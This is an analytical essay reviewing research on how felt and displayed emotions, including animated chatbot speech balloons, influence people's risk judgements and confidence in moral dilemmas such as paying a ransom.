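Lu and colleagues added hope to the study because the two kinds of theory make different predictions about it. In Smith and Ellsworth's ratings, hope is pleasant but goes with uncertainty and with circumstances being in control. If judgments depend on valence, hopeful people should resemble happy people. If they depend on certainty and control, hopeful people should resemble fearful people, at least when they judge ambiguous events.

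Hopeful people resembled happy people. Hope correlated with optimism about both ambiguous events (0.43) and unambiguous ones (0.44), and it still predicted both kinds of optimism when the researchers controlled for the other three emotions. It did not predict risk preference.

A defender of the framework could reasonably object to the questionnaire. It comes from the psychologist C. R. Snyder, who defined hope as arising from a sense of agency and planning in pursuing one's goals. People who score highly on it presumably feel in control, so their optimism may be what the framework predicts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not yet know how best to measure hope. But they chose the scale before they saw the data, and a theory becomes very hard to test if its supporters can reject a measure after the results contradict the theory.

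### From traits to momentary emotions

Lu and colleagues did not replicate Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which made people angry or afraid. They thought it better to confirm the basic associations first and leave inducing emotions to a controlled laboratory. This was sensible, but it means they tested only how irritable people differ from calm people. They did not test what happens when a calm person becomes irritated, which is the important question for chatbots.

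Results for emotional traits are a poor guide to results for momentary emotions. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of both in Chinese students. Among 346 students, neither trait anger nor trait fear predicted choices in the disease problem. The researchers then showed 160 other students a four-minute film, either a horror trailer to frighten them or news footage of children being abused in a nursery to anger them. Everyone then chose between a sure 10 yuan and a one-in-three chance of 30 yuan. Of the angry students, 46% took the gamble, against 24% of the frightened ones. In a second version, students began with 30 yuan and could either give up 20 or take a two-in-three chance of losing it all. Of the angry students, 71% gambled, against 51% of the frightened ones.

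The differences are large, and the students believed that real money depended on their choices. But the experiment had no neutral group, so the gap could come entirely from fear. A crude comparison with the disease problem, where nobody had induced any emotion, suggests that it does. There, 45% of students gambled over gains and 73% over losses, almost the same as the angry students. The tasks were too different to settle the matter, but the comparison gives no sign that anger raised risk taking above its usual level. She and colleagues did find that students who reported stronger anger after the film were more likely to gamble. This could be an effect of anger, or the students who react most strongly to such a film may be more inclined to gamble anyway.

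Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, found nearly the reverse. In one of their two studies of traits, people more prone to anger were more willing to take risks. But when they induced anger or fear in a third study, with 643 Americans, the two emotions did not lead to different judgements of risk. Participants read about either job losses or the mistreatment of employees during the pandemic, then spent at least three minutes writing about something in the pandemic that frightened or angered them. The task did induce the intended emotions. Among those who wrote about the event as if it were happening to them at that moment, the anger group rated their anger at 5.58 on a seven-point scale, against 3.16 in the fear group. Yet these two groups did not differ significantly in their choices in a problem about saving jobs (p = 0.96) or in their optimism about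 five events in their own lives (p = 0.76).

Of the later experiments, this one is closest to Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, and it used an adapted version of their optimism scale. It found almost no difference between anger and fear, and with 643 people, a true difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Two problems may have hidden an effect. The five optimism items correlated poorly with one another, and half the participants had to picture their lives ten years in the future, which weakened the emotions. Still, a result this close to zero in a large, preregistered experiment should count for more than a positive result from a small one.

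The future-picturing task tested psychological distance, meaning how near or far an event feels. Participants who took the distant view were slightly more optimistic than those who stayed immersed (3.42 against 3.16 on a seven-point scale), and an exploratory analysis suggested that reduced fear explained the difference. More surprisingly, in the two earlier studies fear tended to go with caution among people who felt close to events and with risk taking among people who kept them at a distance, although the individual trends were not significant. If distance does weaken the influence of fear, a user who discusses imaginary guerrillas in a faraway country is less likely to show the effects that the framework predicts.

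### Fear is the best-supported case

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples totaling 9,544 people. Some studies measured choices and others measured estimates of risk. On average, fear was associated with more caution (a correlation of 0.22), and the distribution of p-values showed little sign that researchers had published only their successful results.

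Individual correlations ranged widely around this average, from −0.52 to 0.84, so in a few studies frightened people took considerably more risks. The average was higher in studies of people with anxiety disorders (about 0.33) than in studies of trait fear in the general population (0.16) or in experiments that induced fear (0.15). It was also about twice as high when tangible rewards such as money were at stake. But results varied widely even within these groups, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

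Two further findings fit the framework poorly. If fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold, the gap between frightened and angry people should be bigger than the gap between frightened and neutral people. The average gap was smaller when the comparison group was angry (0.13 against 0.25), although this difference was not significant and the two sets of studies differed in other ways. Wake and colleagues also found that experiments in which people reported much more fear did not produce much more caution (r = 0.11, not significant). If fear changed judgement in a uniform way, stronger fear should have a stronger effect.

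### Anger gives conflicting results

Two meta-analyses of induced emotions differ on whether anger affects risk-taking. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) combined 28 experiments. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, anger made people more willing to choose risky or uncertain options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) covers 114 results from 26 articles and reports a small effect of fear and average effects of zero for anger, sadness and happiness.

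The two reviews reach opposite conclusions about both of the theory's central emotions. This may be partly because the 2023 review considered only financial risks. It is probably also because the literature is small and inconsistent, so the choice of which experiments to include can change the result. The 2022 review lists small samples and variation between studies as limitations.

*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* shows in more detail how unstable the effect is, using three experiments that compare anger with a neutral state. Participants wrote about something that had made them angry, or about their usual evening, and watched a matching film clip. They then pumped up balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned five cents, but a balloon that burst paid nothing, and participants had to learn from experience how much they could pump before a balloon burst.

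Angry people took more risks than everyone else in the first experiment, but anger made no overall difference in the other two. Across all three, the effect of anger was 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.65), which is compatible with anything from a modest decrease to a substantial increase in risk-taking. The combined effect was 0.54 for men and −0.21 for women, and only the men's was significant. The researchers suggest that women may feel less certain and less in control when they are angry. This is possible, but they didn't measure either appraisal. The difference between men and women also did not appear in the first experiment, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

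### Little sign that sadness matters for risk

The first balloon experiment also included a sad group, who wrote about a sad event and watched a scene from the film *The Champ*. They behaved like the neutral group (p = 0.48) rather than the angry group, which is evidence against the idea that unpleasant feelings in general drive risk taking. They also did not chase rewards to make up for a loss, as the researchers had thought they might.

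The sad and neutral groups had only 72 people between them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The meta-analyses are stronger evidence, and although they disagree about anger and fear, neither found that sadness changed risk taking. This counts against the framework's prediction that sad people will see risks as larger because they see circumstances as being in control. Either this appraisal doesn't affect choices or other effects of sadness cancel it out.

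### How large an effect to expect

The table gives rough estimates of how someone who feels each emotion compares with someone in a neutral state. The figure for fear is converted from the average correlation of 0.15 in experiments that induced it. The range for anger is a judgement based on the conflicting meta-analyses and the balloon experiments.

| Felt emotion | Likely effect on risk judgements | Rough size in standard deviations |
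| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear | More caution and higher estimates of risk | 0.3, but highly variable |
| Anger | Somewhat more risk taking, if anything | 0 to 0.2 |
| Sadness | None that studies have detected consistently | About 0 |

With an effect size of 0.3, a randomly chosen frightened person would be more cautious than a randomly chosen calm person about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect. At 0.2, the figure is 56%. Effects of this size can matter across millions of users, but they are of very little help in predicting how any one user will respond.

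A chatbot would probably have a smaller effect than these experiments found, because they used much stronger methods to provoke emotion. In the second and third balloon experiments, the writing task and film clip raised people's anger by 3.2 and 1.7 standard deviations, but their risk taking hardly changed. An animated speech balloon is unlikely to make anyone that angry. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025) describes two preregistered studies of more ordinary upsetting material, in which negative news did not change people's willingness to accept known or unknown odds.

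These estimates also come mostly from incidental emotions. Ferrer and Ellis (2021) pooled eight experiments in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* and concluded that the two kinds of emotion may affect risk perceptions and intentions differently. A user who becomes angry about the kidnapping could therefore respond differently from one who is annoyed by the chatbot.

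None of these studies measured decision certainty. If felt anger shifted users' confidence by 0.2 standard deviations, the top of the range for risk, and confidence ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, the shift would be four points. But the 0.2 comes from research on gambles and life events, not on confidence.

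## From the chatbot's display to the user's judgement

All the experiments on anger and fear begin with a person who feels something. In the ransom conversation, we know only that a speech balloon erupted on a screen. The appraisal-tendency framework makes no prediction from that unless we also assume that the user feels a particular emotion in response.

Results are hard to interpret because they depend on the assumption that users come to feel the emotion a chatbot displays. If an angry display left users exactly as confident as before, the framework might be wrong about anger, or the users might never have become angry. A change in confidence would be just as ambiguous, because a display can change someone's mind without making them feel anything.

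Emotions-as-social-information theory, which the psychologist Gerben van Kleef proposed in 2009, describes how displays of emotion affect the people who see them. The theory does not require the display to be sincere, so it can apply to emotion displayed by an animated balloon.

In the theory, one person's display of emotion can affect another's judgement by two routes. Suppose your manager drops a report on your desk with an angry look. You may become angry or nervous yourself and act on that feeling, which is the felt route. Or, even if you stay calm, you may conclude that the client hated the report and start checking the figures, which is the inference route.

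According to the theory, people are influenced more by inference when they are willing and able to think carefully and the display seems appropriate, and more by their feelings when they are hurried or distracted, or find the display out of place. In *The Social Effects of Emotions* (2022), van Kleef and Côté describe negotiation experiments in which people with plenty of time inferred that an angry opponent was ambitious and unlikely to give way, so they conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. People under time pressure drew no such inference and treated both opponents alike. Moderate anger led to larger concessions than no anger, but very intense anger led to smaller ones because people thought it inappropriate. A user alone with a chatbot usually has time to think, which favours inference, but an erupting cartoon in a discussion of a kidnapping may well seem inappropriate.

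### Catching an emotion and answering it

In emotional contagion, people come to feel an emotion that someone else displays. The traditional explanation is that we automatically imitate the other person's expression, and feedback from our own facial muscles then produces the feeling. The evidence for this explanation is weak. In a 2001 experiment, Hess and Blairy showed people video clips of faces expressing anger, disgust, happiness and sadness. Viewers imitated all four expressions but reported matching feelings only for happiness and sadness, and the imitation did not account for those feelings.

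A speech balloon has no face to copy, but people also catch anger from text messages in online bargaining, so contagion must have causes other than copying faces. One candidate is social appraisal, in which people use someone else's reaction to judge a situation before reacting to it. Fischer and colleagues (2004) found that students responded more angrily to a poor grade when other students were angry about it, and more sadly when the others were sad. Another candidate is perspective taking, in which people imagine themselves in the other's position. Van Kleef and Côté say that there is little direct causal evidence for either.

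How a user catches a chatbot's anger could determine how it affects their judgement. If they pick up only the feeling, the certainty that comes with anger could make them surer of whatever they already believe, so a user who favours paying the ransom would hold that view more firmly. But if they catch the anger through social appraisal, they also take on some of the chatbot's reasons for it. Their anger is then about the violence that the money would fund, which is a reason against paying. The prediction that caught anger makes users firmer in their views therefore assumes that they catch the feeling without the reasons.

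Users may also respond to a display with a different emotion, as people sometimes respond to anger with fear, to disappointment with guilt, and to sadness with sympathy. The framework associates fear with uncertainty, so fear should make a user less certain. But in one negotiation experiment, an opponent's anger frightened people more when the opponent was powerful and they were weak than when the reverse was true. A chatbot can't dismiss its user or call off a deal, so it's hard to see why the user would be afraid of it. The user might still become more afraid of what the guerrillas will do.

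Guilt seems more plausible in a moral discussion, because a user could take the anger as a reproach for being willing to fund violence. This would make them doubt their choice directly, without any general sense of uncertainty. However, the research on guilt concerns displays of disappointment, and observers felt more guilt when the disappointed person belonged to their own group. Few users are likely to think of a chatbot as a member of their group.

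Researchers know little about when people catch an emotion and when they respond with a different one. This is a serious gap for applying the framework to chatbots, because catching a chatbot's anger and responding to it with fear should have opposite effects on a user's certainty.

A simpler reaction to an angry chatbot is dislike. Angry people make a bad impression, and in bargaining experiments people were more likely to deceive an angry opponent because they had become angry in return. A user who dislikes the chatbot may reject its argument out of annoyance and become more certain of their own position. An experimenter could easily mistake this increase for the carryover of certainty that the framework predicts.

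### How the effect shrinks

Suppose that an angry balloon raises users' anger by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of anger raises their certainty by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but 0.2 is generous given the research on anger and risk. If felt anger is the only route, the effect of the balloon on certainty is the product of the two links:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations

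An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is 1.2 points on a 100-point confidence scale with a standard deviation of 20. An experimenter would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 400 for an effect of 0.2. Any further condition that must hold reduces the average effect again. If half the users realise that the cartoon has annoyed them and discount the feeling completely, the average effect falls to 0.03.

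Several routes can also operate at once, and their effects add up. Suppose the balloon also raises users' fear by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of fear lowers certainty by 0.3, which contributes −0.03. Suppose also that users treat the displayed anger as evidence against their choice, which lowers their certainty by another 0.10. The total is then 0.06 − 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07. The experimenter would see users become slightly less certain, even though their own anger was making them more certain, as the framework predicts.

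### Angry and frightened faces before a gamble

One experiment seems to show a much larger effect of displays on judgement. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* (Habib, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015), 63 students made 50 choices between a sure amount and a gamble of equal expected value. Before each choice, one group saw an angry face for three seconds, another saw a frightened face, and a control group saw no face. Half the choices described the sure option as keeping part of an initial sum, and half as losing part of it. No real money was at stake.

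| Group | Chose the gamble when the sure option was a gain | Chose the gamble when the sure option was a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry faces | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| No face | 35.8% | 51.0% |
| Frightened faces | 24.8% | 57.6% |

For gains, the results match what the framework predicts for people who feel anger and fear. For losses, the groups did not differ significantly, which the framework doesn't explain. Habib and colleagues suggest that people dislike a sure loss so much that a picture can't change their choice. The statistical evidence is also modest, since the difference between frightened faces and no face is significant only on a one-tailed test.

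To check that the pictures produced emotions, the researchers showed the same faces to 26 other people. The angry faces raised viewers' ratings of their own anger from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale and left their fear unchanged, so the viewers became angrier themselves rather than afraid of the anger they saw. The frightened faces raised fear from 1.4 to 3.5.

The increase in anger seems too small to explain the increase in gambling. Anger rose by about 0.49 standard deviations, while the angry faces increased gambling for gains by 0.67. If anger carried the whole effect, each standard deviation of anger would have to raise gambling by about 1.4 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people doing different things. But much larger increases in anger hardly changed risk taking in the experiments where people pumped up balloons on a screen.

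So either the result for angry faces is largely due to chance, which is quite possible with about 20 people per group, or the faces affected choices in some way other than through felt anger. The inference route is unlikely here, because the people in the photographs were not reacting to the gamble and their expressions carried no information about it. A chatbot's anger, however, does appear to be about the question under discussion, so users can draw inferences from it.

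### Reverse appraisal

A person's emotion depends on how they appraise an event, so an observer who knows what happened and sees the emotion can infer the appraisal. Psychologists call this reverse appraisal. If one driver shouts at another after a collision, bystanders will probably conclude that the driver who is shouting blames the other.

People use others' emotions to interpret an event even when they know almost nothing about it. In *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions* (2015), van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt asked 179 Americans to imagine a friend describing a car accident without saying who had caused it. When the friend expressed anger, participants rated another person's responsibility at 4.65 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90 when the friend expressed no emotion and 3.39 when the friend expressed regret. Regret instead made them hold the friend more responsible. In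 a different scenario, van Doorn and colleagues found that people also took anger as a sign of injustice. Participants only read that a friend was angry and had no reason to doubt it, so the study doesn't show whether people would draw the same conclusions from a cartoon.

Reverse appraisal can be written as an application of Bayes' rule. Let x be the event, e the displayed emotion and a a possible appraisal. The observer's belief about the appraisal after seeing the display is

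p(a | e, x) = p(e | a, x) p(a | x) / p(e | x)

Here p(a | x) is how likely the observer thought the appraisal was before the display, and p(e | a, x) is how likely the display would be if the expresser had made that appraisal. The denominator, p(e | x), is the overall probability of the display.

Suppose a user has read the chatbot's argument against the ransom but hasn't yet noticed the animation. They think there is a 30% chance that the chatbot regards paying as a grave wrong, and a 70% chance that it sees a close call. They also assume that it would show anger 60% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. When the balloon erupts, the probability that the chatbot sees a grave wrong becomes

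(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

This is a belief about the chatbot, and it affects the user's own judgement only if they think the chatbot's view is worth something. Suppose they are 80% confident that paying is acceptable. They think the chatbot would see a grave wrong 70% of the time if paying really were wrong, and 20% of the time if it were acceptable. An angry balloon then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 if paying is wrong and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 if it is acceptable. The probability that paying is wrong rises from 20% to

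(0.45 × 0.2) / (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

The user's confidence in paying has fallen from 80% to 64%, and this could have happened without them feeling anything. If they had thought the animation was just decoration and equally likely to appear whatever the chatbot's view, it would have changed neither belief. The same is true if they see the anger as genuine but have no respect for the chatbot's moral judgement.

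Under the same assumptions, a user who was only 55% confident that paying is right would end up 65% confident that it is wrong. Their decision certainty rises by ten points even though they have moved towards the chatbot's position. An experimenter who recorded users' certainty but not their stance might take this as support for the framework.

The reasoning in this example is sound, but its premise is false when researchers assign angry balloons at random. The user then makes the same kind of mistake as users in Batista and Griffiths's model, who treat a sycophantic chatbot's examples as independent evidence.

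An angry display might also make the chatbot seem more confident. Hareli and Hess (2010) found that people judged someone who reacted angrily to blame as more self-confident than someone who reacted sadly. If users defer to advisers who seem confident, that impression would add to the display's influence.

### Dilemmas and negotiations with virtual agents

The most detailed tests of reverse appraisal come from Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch, Peter Carnevale and their colleagues at the University of Southern California. In these tests, animated characters with human faces, called virtual agents, reacted to events in games.

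In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 people play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They got five points each if both cooperated and four each if both defected, but a player who defected against a cooperator got seven and left the other with two. The agent defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. One version of the agent smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the participant, while the other swapped the two expressions. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second.

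Both versions used the same two expressions, so their effect depended on the event each one followed, as reverse appraisal predicts. A smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the agent wants to cooperate, while a smile after a betrayal suggests that it wanted to win.

In a larger experiment, 1,256 people imagined playing one round and watched a video of the agent's reaction. They rated how satisfied the agent was with the outcome, how much it blamed itself, how much it blamed them, and how likely it was to cooperate next time. People thought an angry agent was dissatisfied and blamed them. The agent's emotion changed whether they expected cooperation only in combination with the outcome of the round. Averaged across all outcomes, it had no significant effect.

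Mediation tests then estimated how much of a display's effect passed through people's beliefs about the agent's appraisals. When the participant had exploited the agent, its anger lowered expectations of cooperation by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale through these beliefs. The belief that the agent blamed the participant accounted for 0.56 of the 0.84 points. In a separate experiment in which people played the game, perceived appraisals also mediated the effects of joy and regret on their decisions in three of four cases. The exception was joy after the agent had exploited the participant.

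De Melo and colleagues never measured what participants felt, so they couldn't rule out felt emotion as an alternative explanation even where perceived appraisals fully explained an effect, though they argued otherwise. Someone who thinks an agent blames them may also feel guilty or nervous, and those feelings could be what changes their expectations. In another experiment, the researchers manipulated the appraisals directly by replacing the faces with written statements of them, and expectations followed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that information about appraisals is enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that feelings play no part when people see a face.

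They also measured only satisfaction and blame. They left certainty and other appraisals for later work, although certainty matters most for the framework's prediction about confidence.

Negotiation is a closer parallel to the ransom conversation because the agent openly pursues a different goal from the participant's. In *The Effect of Virtual Agents’ Emotion Displays and Appraisals* (2012), de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch asked 204 people to imagine selling mobile phones to an agent called David. The participants' opening offer was worth 655 of a possible 760 points to them. After watching David's reaction, they made another offer and rated how they thought he saw the first one.

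| David's display | Average concession in points | How well the offer seemed to suit him (1–7) | How much he seemed to blame the participant (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 97 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Joy | 52 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Sadness | 77 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Anger | 138 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Guilt | 126 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

People conceded significantly more to anger than to joy. But the 41-point increase from neutral to angry was not significant, and that is the comparison that corresponds to adding anger to a plain chatbot message.

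The mediation tests suggested that people conceded more to an angry agent because they thought the offer was bad for it. But the sad agent seemed just as dissatisfied as the angry one, and people conceded less to it than to the neutral agent. The difference between anger and sadness was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. If it is real, something else about anger also mattered, perhaps the stronger impression of blame.

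Conceding to an opponent is also different from agreeing with them. A seller who lowers the price because the buyer looks furious may still think the original price was fair. The user in the ransom discussion has no deal to lose, so they don't have the fear of deadlock that makes negotiators concede. The chatbot's anger can change their view only if they treat it as a reason to change their mind.

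In an experiment by van Kleef and colleagues (2015), students gave their opinion on an educational issue and then received angry statements and emoticons from classmates. Some later voted against their original preference. Across the researchers' persuasion studies, displayed emotions had more influence on people who were not under heavy mental load, which suggests that people were drawing inferences from those emotions. But students may care what their classmates think of them, and other research has found that people give in to an angry group because they expect it to reject them. A user has much less reason to worry that a chatbot will reject them.

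### When feeling and inference pull in opposite directions

If people differ in which route they follow, a display may affect nearly everyone and still have an average effect close to zero. In *Physiological evidence for a dual process model* (2014), Choi, de Melo and colleagues tried to separate the routes by measuring how strongly people's bodies react to emotional material. They first recorded how much 50 volunteers' hands sweated while viewing a standard set of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, and used the results to sort the volunteers into a more reactive and a less reactive group.

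Everyone then played the prisoner's dilemma with three virtual agents that followed the same strategy but displayed different emotions. A "strong" agent showed anger when the participant exploited it and sadness when both players defected. A "soft" agent showed joy when both cooperated and regret when it exploited the participant. A "cooperative" agent showed all four. The table gives the share of rounds in which people cooperated, for the 36 participants whose results the researchers list.

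| Group | Strong agent | Soft agent | Cooperative agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More reactive (15 people) | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Less reactive (21 people) | 41% | 31% | 52% |

The more reactive people cooperated least with the agent that showed only anger and sadness, as expected if they were catching its negative feelings. The less reactive people cooperated more with that agent than with the soft one. Choi and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that less reactive people would take anger as a sign of high demands and regret as a sign of weakness.

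Weighting the groups by size gives an average of 33% for the strong agent and 34% for the soft one. An experimenter who didn't separate the groups would have concluded that the type of agent made no difference, even though each group had responded to it quite strongly, in opposite directions. The same could happen with an angry chatbot if some users hold firmer and others give way.

The evidence that the two groups followed different routes is indirect. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel or to infer, and people who sweat more at unpleasant pictures may differ in other ways, such as how closely they pay attention. Sweating is also a sign of arousal in general, not of a particular emotion, so the more reactive players could have been frightened, irritated or both. In a pilot with 79 people playing a different game, the two groups cooperated at similar rates, so the evidence for opposite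 patterns comes from one small experiment.

### A person or a program

Reverse appraisal assumes that whoever shows an emotion has appraised the situation, so users who think a chatbot has no view of the hostage crisis should learn nothing from its anger. The experiments with Ethan, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, and with David do not settle this, because the researchers gave the agents human names and participants may have thought that a person was controlling the agents.

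In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale told some participants they were playing against a computer program and others they were playing against an anonymous person represented by an animated figure. Everyone actually played against the same program. The study compared two theories. According to the "computers as social actors" theory, people automatically respond to a machine with social features much as they would to a person. The other theory holds that a machine's social influence grows with how much of a mind people think it has.

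In the negotiation experiment, 72 people sold phones to an agent that looked either angry or neutral. Those who thought they faced a person conceded 287 points to the angry buyer and 102 to the neutral one. Those who thought they faced a computer conceded 167 points to the angry buyer and 157 to the neutral one. Anger therefore had a large effect when it seemed to come from a person (r = 0.50) and almost none when it seemed to come from a computer (r = 0.03).

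De Melo and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether these effects differed. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.04, so the difference is probably real. But the reported statistics imply that only 12 people saw the angry buyer and thought it was a person. For the computer, the statistics are compatible with anger reducing concessions by as much as 83 points or increasing them by as much as 102, so they don't rule out a moderate effect.

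The other experiment in the same paper used the prisoner's dilemma and again compared cooperative with competitive expressions. The effect was again statistically significant only when participants believed they were playing with a person. Cooperation then differed by 18 percentage points between the two kinds of expression, compared with 10 when participants believed they were playing with a computer. The same rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.5 for the difference between these effects, so this experiment provides hardly any evidence that the belief mattered.

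These results give reason to expect a chatbot's anger to have less influence than a person's. But they date from 2013, and the opponents only made moves and changed their expressions. Present-day chatbots explain their reasoning and answer objections, so users may be more willing to believe they have a view worth considering. In the Bayesian example, this would make the anger more informative about the chatbot's view and the view more informative about the ransom. Beliefs about machines could also weaken the felt route. Other researchers have found that people accept unfair offers more readily from computers than from people, and show less activity in a brain region associated with negative emotion when the unfair offer comes from a computer.

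### What each account predicts

The table lists the expected effects when a chatbot shows anger or sadness while opposing or supporting the user's choice. It adds a fourth account in which the emotion is irrelevant. A moving balloon may draw attention to the message, so the user reads the argument more carefully or remembers it better. If so, any equally lively animation would have the same effect. "Firmer" means more certain of the original choice. "Towards the chatbot" means less certain of it, or a change of sides if the shift is large enough.

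| Account | Angry, opposes the user | Angry, agrees with the user | Sad, opposes the user | Sad, agrees with the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user catches the emotion | Firmer | Firmer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The user answers with another emotion | Less certain, from fear or guilt | Less certain if afraid; little reason for guilt | Depends on whom the user feels sorry for | Depends on whom the user feels sorry for |
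| The user infers the chatbot's view | Towards the chatbot | Firmer | Towards the chatbot, probably less than with anger | Firmer, if the sadness is about the hostage |
| Movement attracts attention | Towards the chatbot | Firmer | Towards the chatbot, less if the animation is slower | Firmer, less if the animation is slower |

When an angry chatbot opposes the user, three of the four accounts predict that the user will become less sure. That result would be evidence against anger caught from the chatbot as the main influence, but it wouldn't identify the cause. If users became more sure, the framework could explain it, but so could dislike of the chatbot.

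Including a chatbot that agrees with the user helps to separate these explanations. If users catch the chatbot's anger, they should become more certain whichever side it takes, because the certainty attaches to what they already believe. If they instead draw inferences from the anger, it should weaken their confidence when the chatbot disagrees and strengthen it when the chatbot agrees. If the anger makes them dislike the chatbot, that pattern should reverse, since people may not welcome support from a chatbot that irritates them. Fear should lower confidence in both cases.

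The predictions for sadness are weaker. A user who catches the chatbot's sadness has no particular sense of certainty to carry over, although they may examine its argument more carefully. If the user feels sympathy, its effect depends on whom it is for. Sympathy for the people whom the guerrillas might kill with the money is a reason against paying, while sympathy for the hostage's family is a reason in favour. If the user instead infers the chatbot's view from its display, sadness suggests that it sees a loss but not necessarily a wrong, so the user's choice meets a less pointed objection than it would from anger. Even a chatbot that supports paying could weaken the user's confidence by looking sad, if the user concludes that it regards the payment as a regrettable last resort.

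## Angry and sad chat balloons: the most direct test

Zhang and colleagues recruited 147 people through the online platform Prolific and gave each of them four moral dilemmas. Two were about a ransom. In one, the participant is a president deciding whether to pay guerrillas a million dollars for a kidnapped journalist, although the guerrillas will spend the money on weapons and many people will die. In the other, Congress has already approved the payment and the president can veto it. The other two dilemmas were about an aid team in a country where the ethnic majority is persecuting a minority. An armed group threatens to kill the minority passengers on an approaching bus unless the team leader hands over an employee. Participants judge whether it is acceptable to hand the employee over in one version, and to let the employee escape through a secret tunnel in the other.

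Participants first judged whether the action was acceptable and said how certain they were. An AI assistant then opposed their choice, whichever it was, by describing in about two sentences the harm it would lead to, and they answered again. One group read the assistant's messages in balloons animated to look angry, another in balloons animated to look sad, and a third in plain balloons that didn't move.

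All three groups got the same replies, because only the balloon was supposed to carry emotion. But the wording isn't very neutral. The assistant told people who refused to pay the ransom that the guerrillas would "brutally behead" the journalist and that this would devastate his family. Everyone read such language, so it can't explain a difference between the groups, but it does affect how angry or sad the assistant seemed. The paper's list of replies also repeats the ransom text under both aid-team dilemmas, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check what the assistant wrote in half of the trials.

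The paper dates from December 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a fuller version since then.

### Making a balloon look angry

The balloons come from a set of 30 that An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed and describe in *AniBalloons*. They collected 336 animations from design websites and kept the 230 that conveyed emotion through movement rather than a face or a word. Designers then noted the main figure's movement, its timing and the effects around the figure. Angry figures tended to tense part of the body, as in clenching a fist, while sad ones cried, lay down or melted. The team applied these patterns to a rounded rectangle with no facial features. Three professional animators reviewed the drafts and suggested, for example, that an angry balloon spit fire instead of steam.

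The 40 people who tried to name the emotions did worse with sadness than with anger, and a majority recognised sadness in only three of the five sad designs. For the balloon that lies down, 40% of viewers chose sadness and 40% chose calmness. Viewers also had an easier task than chatbot users would, because they picked from a short list of emotions, saw designs for all six, and had no argument to read at the same time.

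These viewers also rated the angry balloons as unpleasant and exciting, and the sad ones as unpleasant and calm. So an angry balloon differs from a sad one in energy as well as emotion. If the angry balloon has more influence, the reason could be the anger or just the livelier movement.

Animation can change how people see a chatbot even without anger. An and colleagues showed 70 people a scripted customer service chat in which the bot's balloons were either animated or still. The animated balloons expressed joy, calmness, fear, sadness and surprise, but not anger. People who saw them found the bot more likeable (4.69 against 3.80 on a seven-point scale) and warmer (4.54 against 3.38). One participant felt sorry for the bot when it cried because it couldn't help. A still balloon is therefore an imperfect comparison for an angry animated one, because the two differ in animation as well as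 anger.

### The result

Zhang and colleagues combined each participant's two answers into a score called the reversal certainty shift:

RCS = (−1)ⁿ × (x₂ − x₁)

The first answer, x₁, and the second, x₂, lie on a scale from −3 (certain that the action is acceptable) to +3 (certain that it is not). The exponent n is 0 for people who first chose "acceptable" and 1 for everyone else. The score is therefore positive when someone moves away from their first choice and negative when they become surer of it.

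The average score, adjusted for people's mood, utilitarian beliefs, gender and age, was 0.811 with the angry balloon, 0.453 with the sad balloon and 0.343 with the plain one. People in the plain group therefore moved somewhat toward the assistant's position, although a little of that movement may come from answering the same question twice, since no group answered twice without reading a reply. Compared with the plain balloon, the angry balloon more than doubled the movement, adding 0.47 points, or about 8% of the length of the scale.

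Few people changed sides in the four dilemmas (11.2%, 9.1%, 16.9% and 18.3%), and Zhang and colleagues report that significantly more kept their side. They don't break these figures down by balloon, so we can't tell whether the angry balloon made anyone more likely to change their mind.

### One score for two kinds of change

The paper presents the reversal certainty shift as a measure of decision certainty, which on this scale is an answer's distance from zero. The score also counts movement across zero to the other side, so it measures something different. The table shows five hypothetical participants, all of whom first chose "acceptable".

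| First answer | Second answer | Score | Change in decision certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 points less certain |
| −3 | +1 | 4 | 2 points less certain |
| −2 | +2 | 4 | No change |
| −1 | +3 | 4 | 2 points more certain |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 points more certain |

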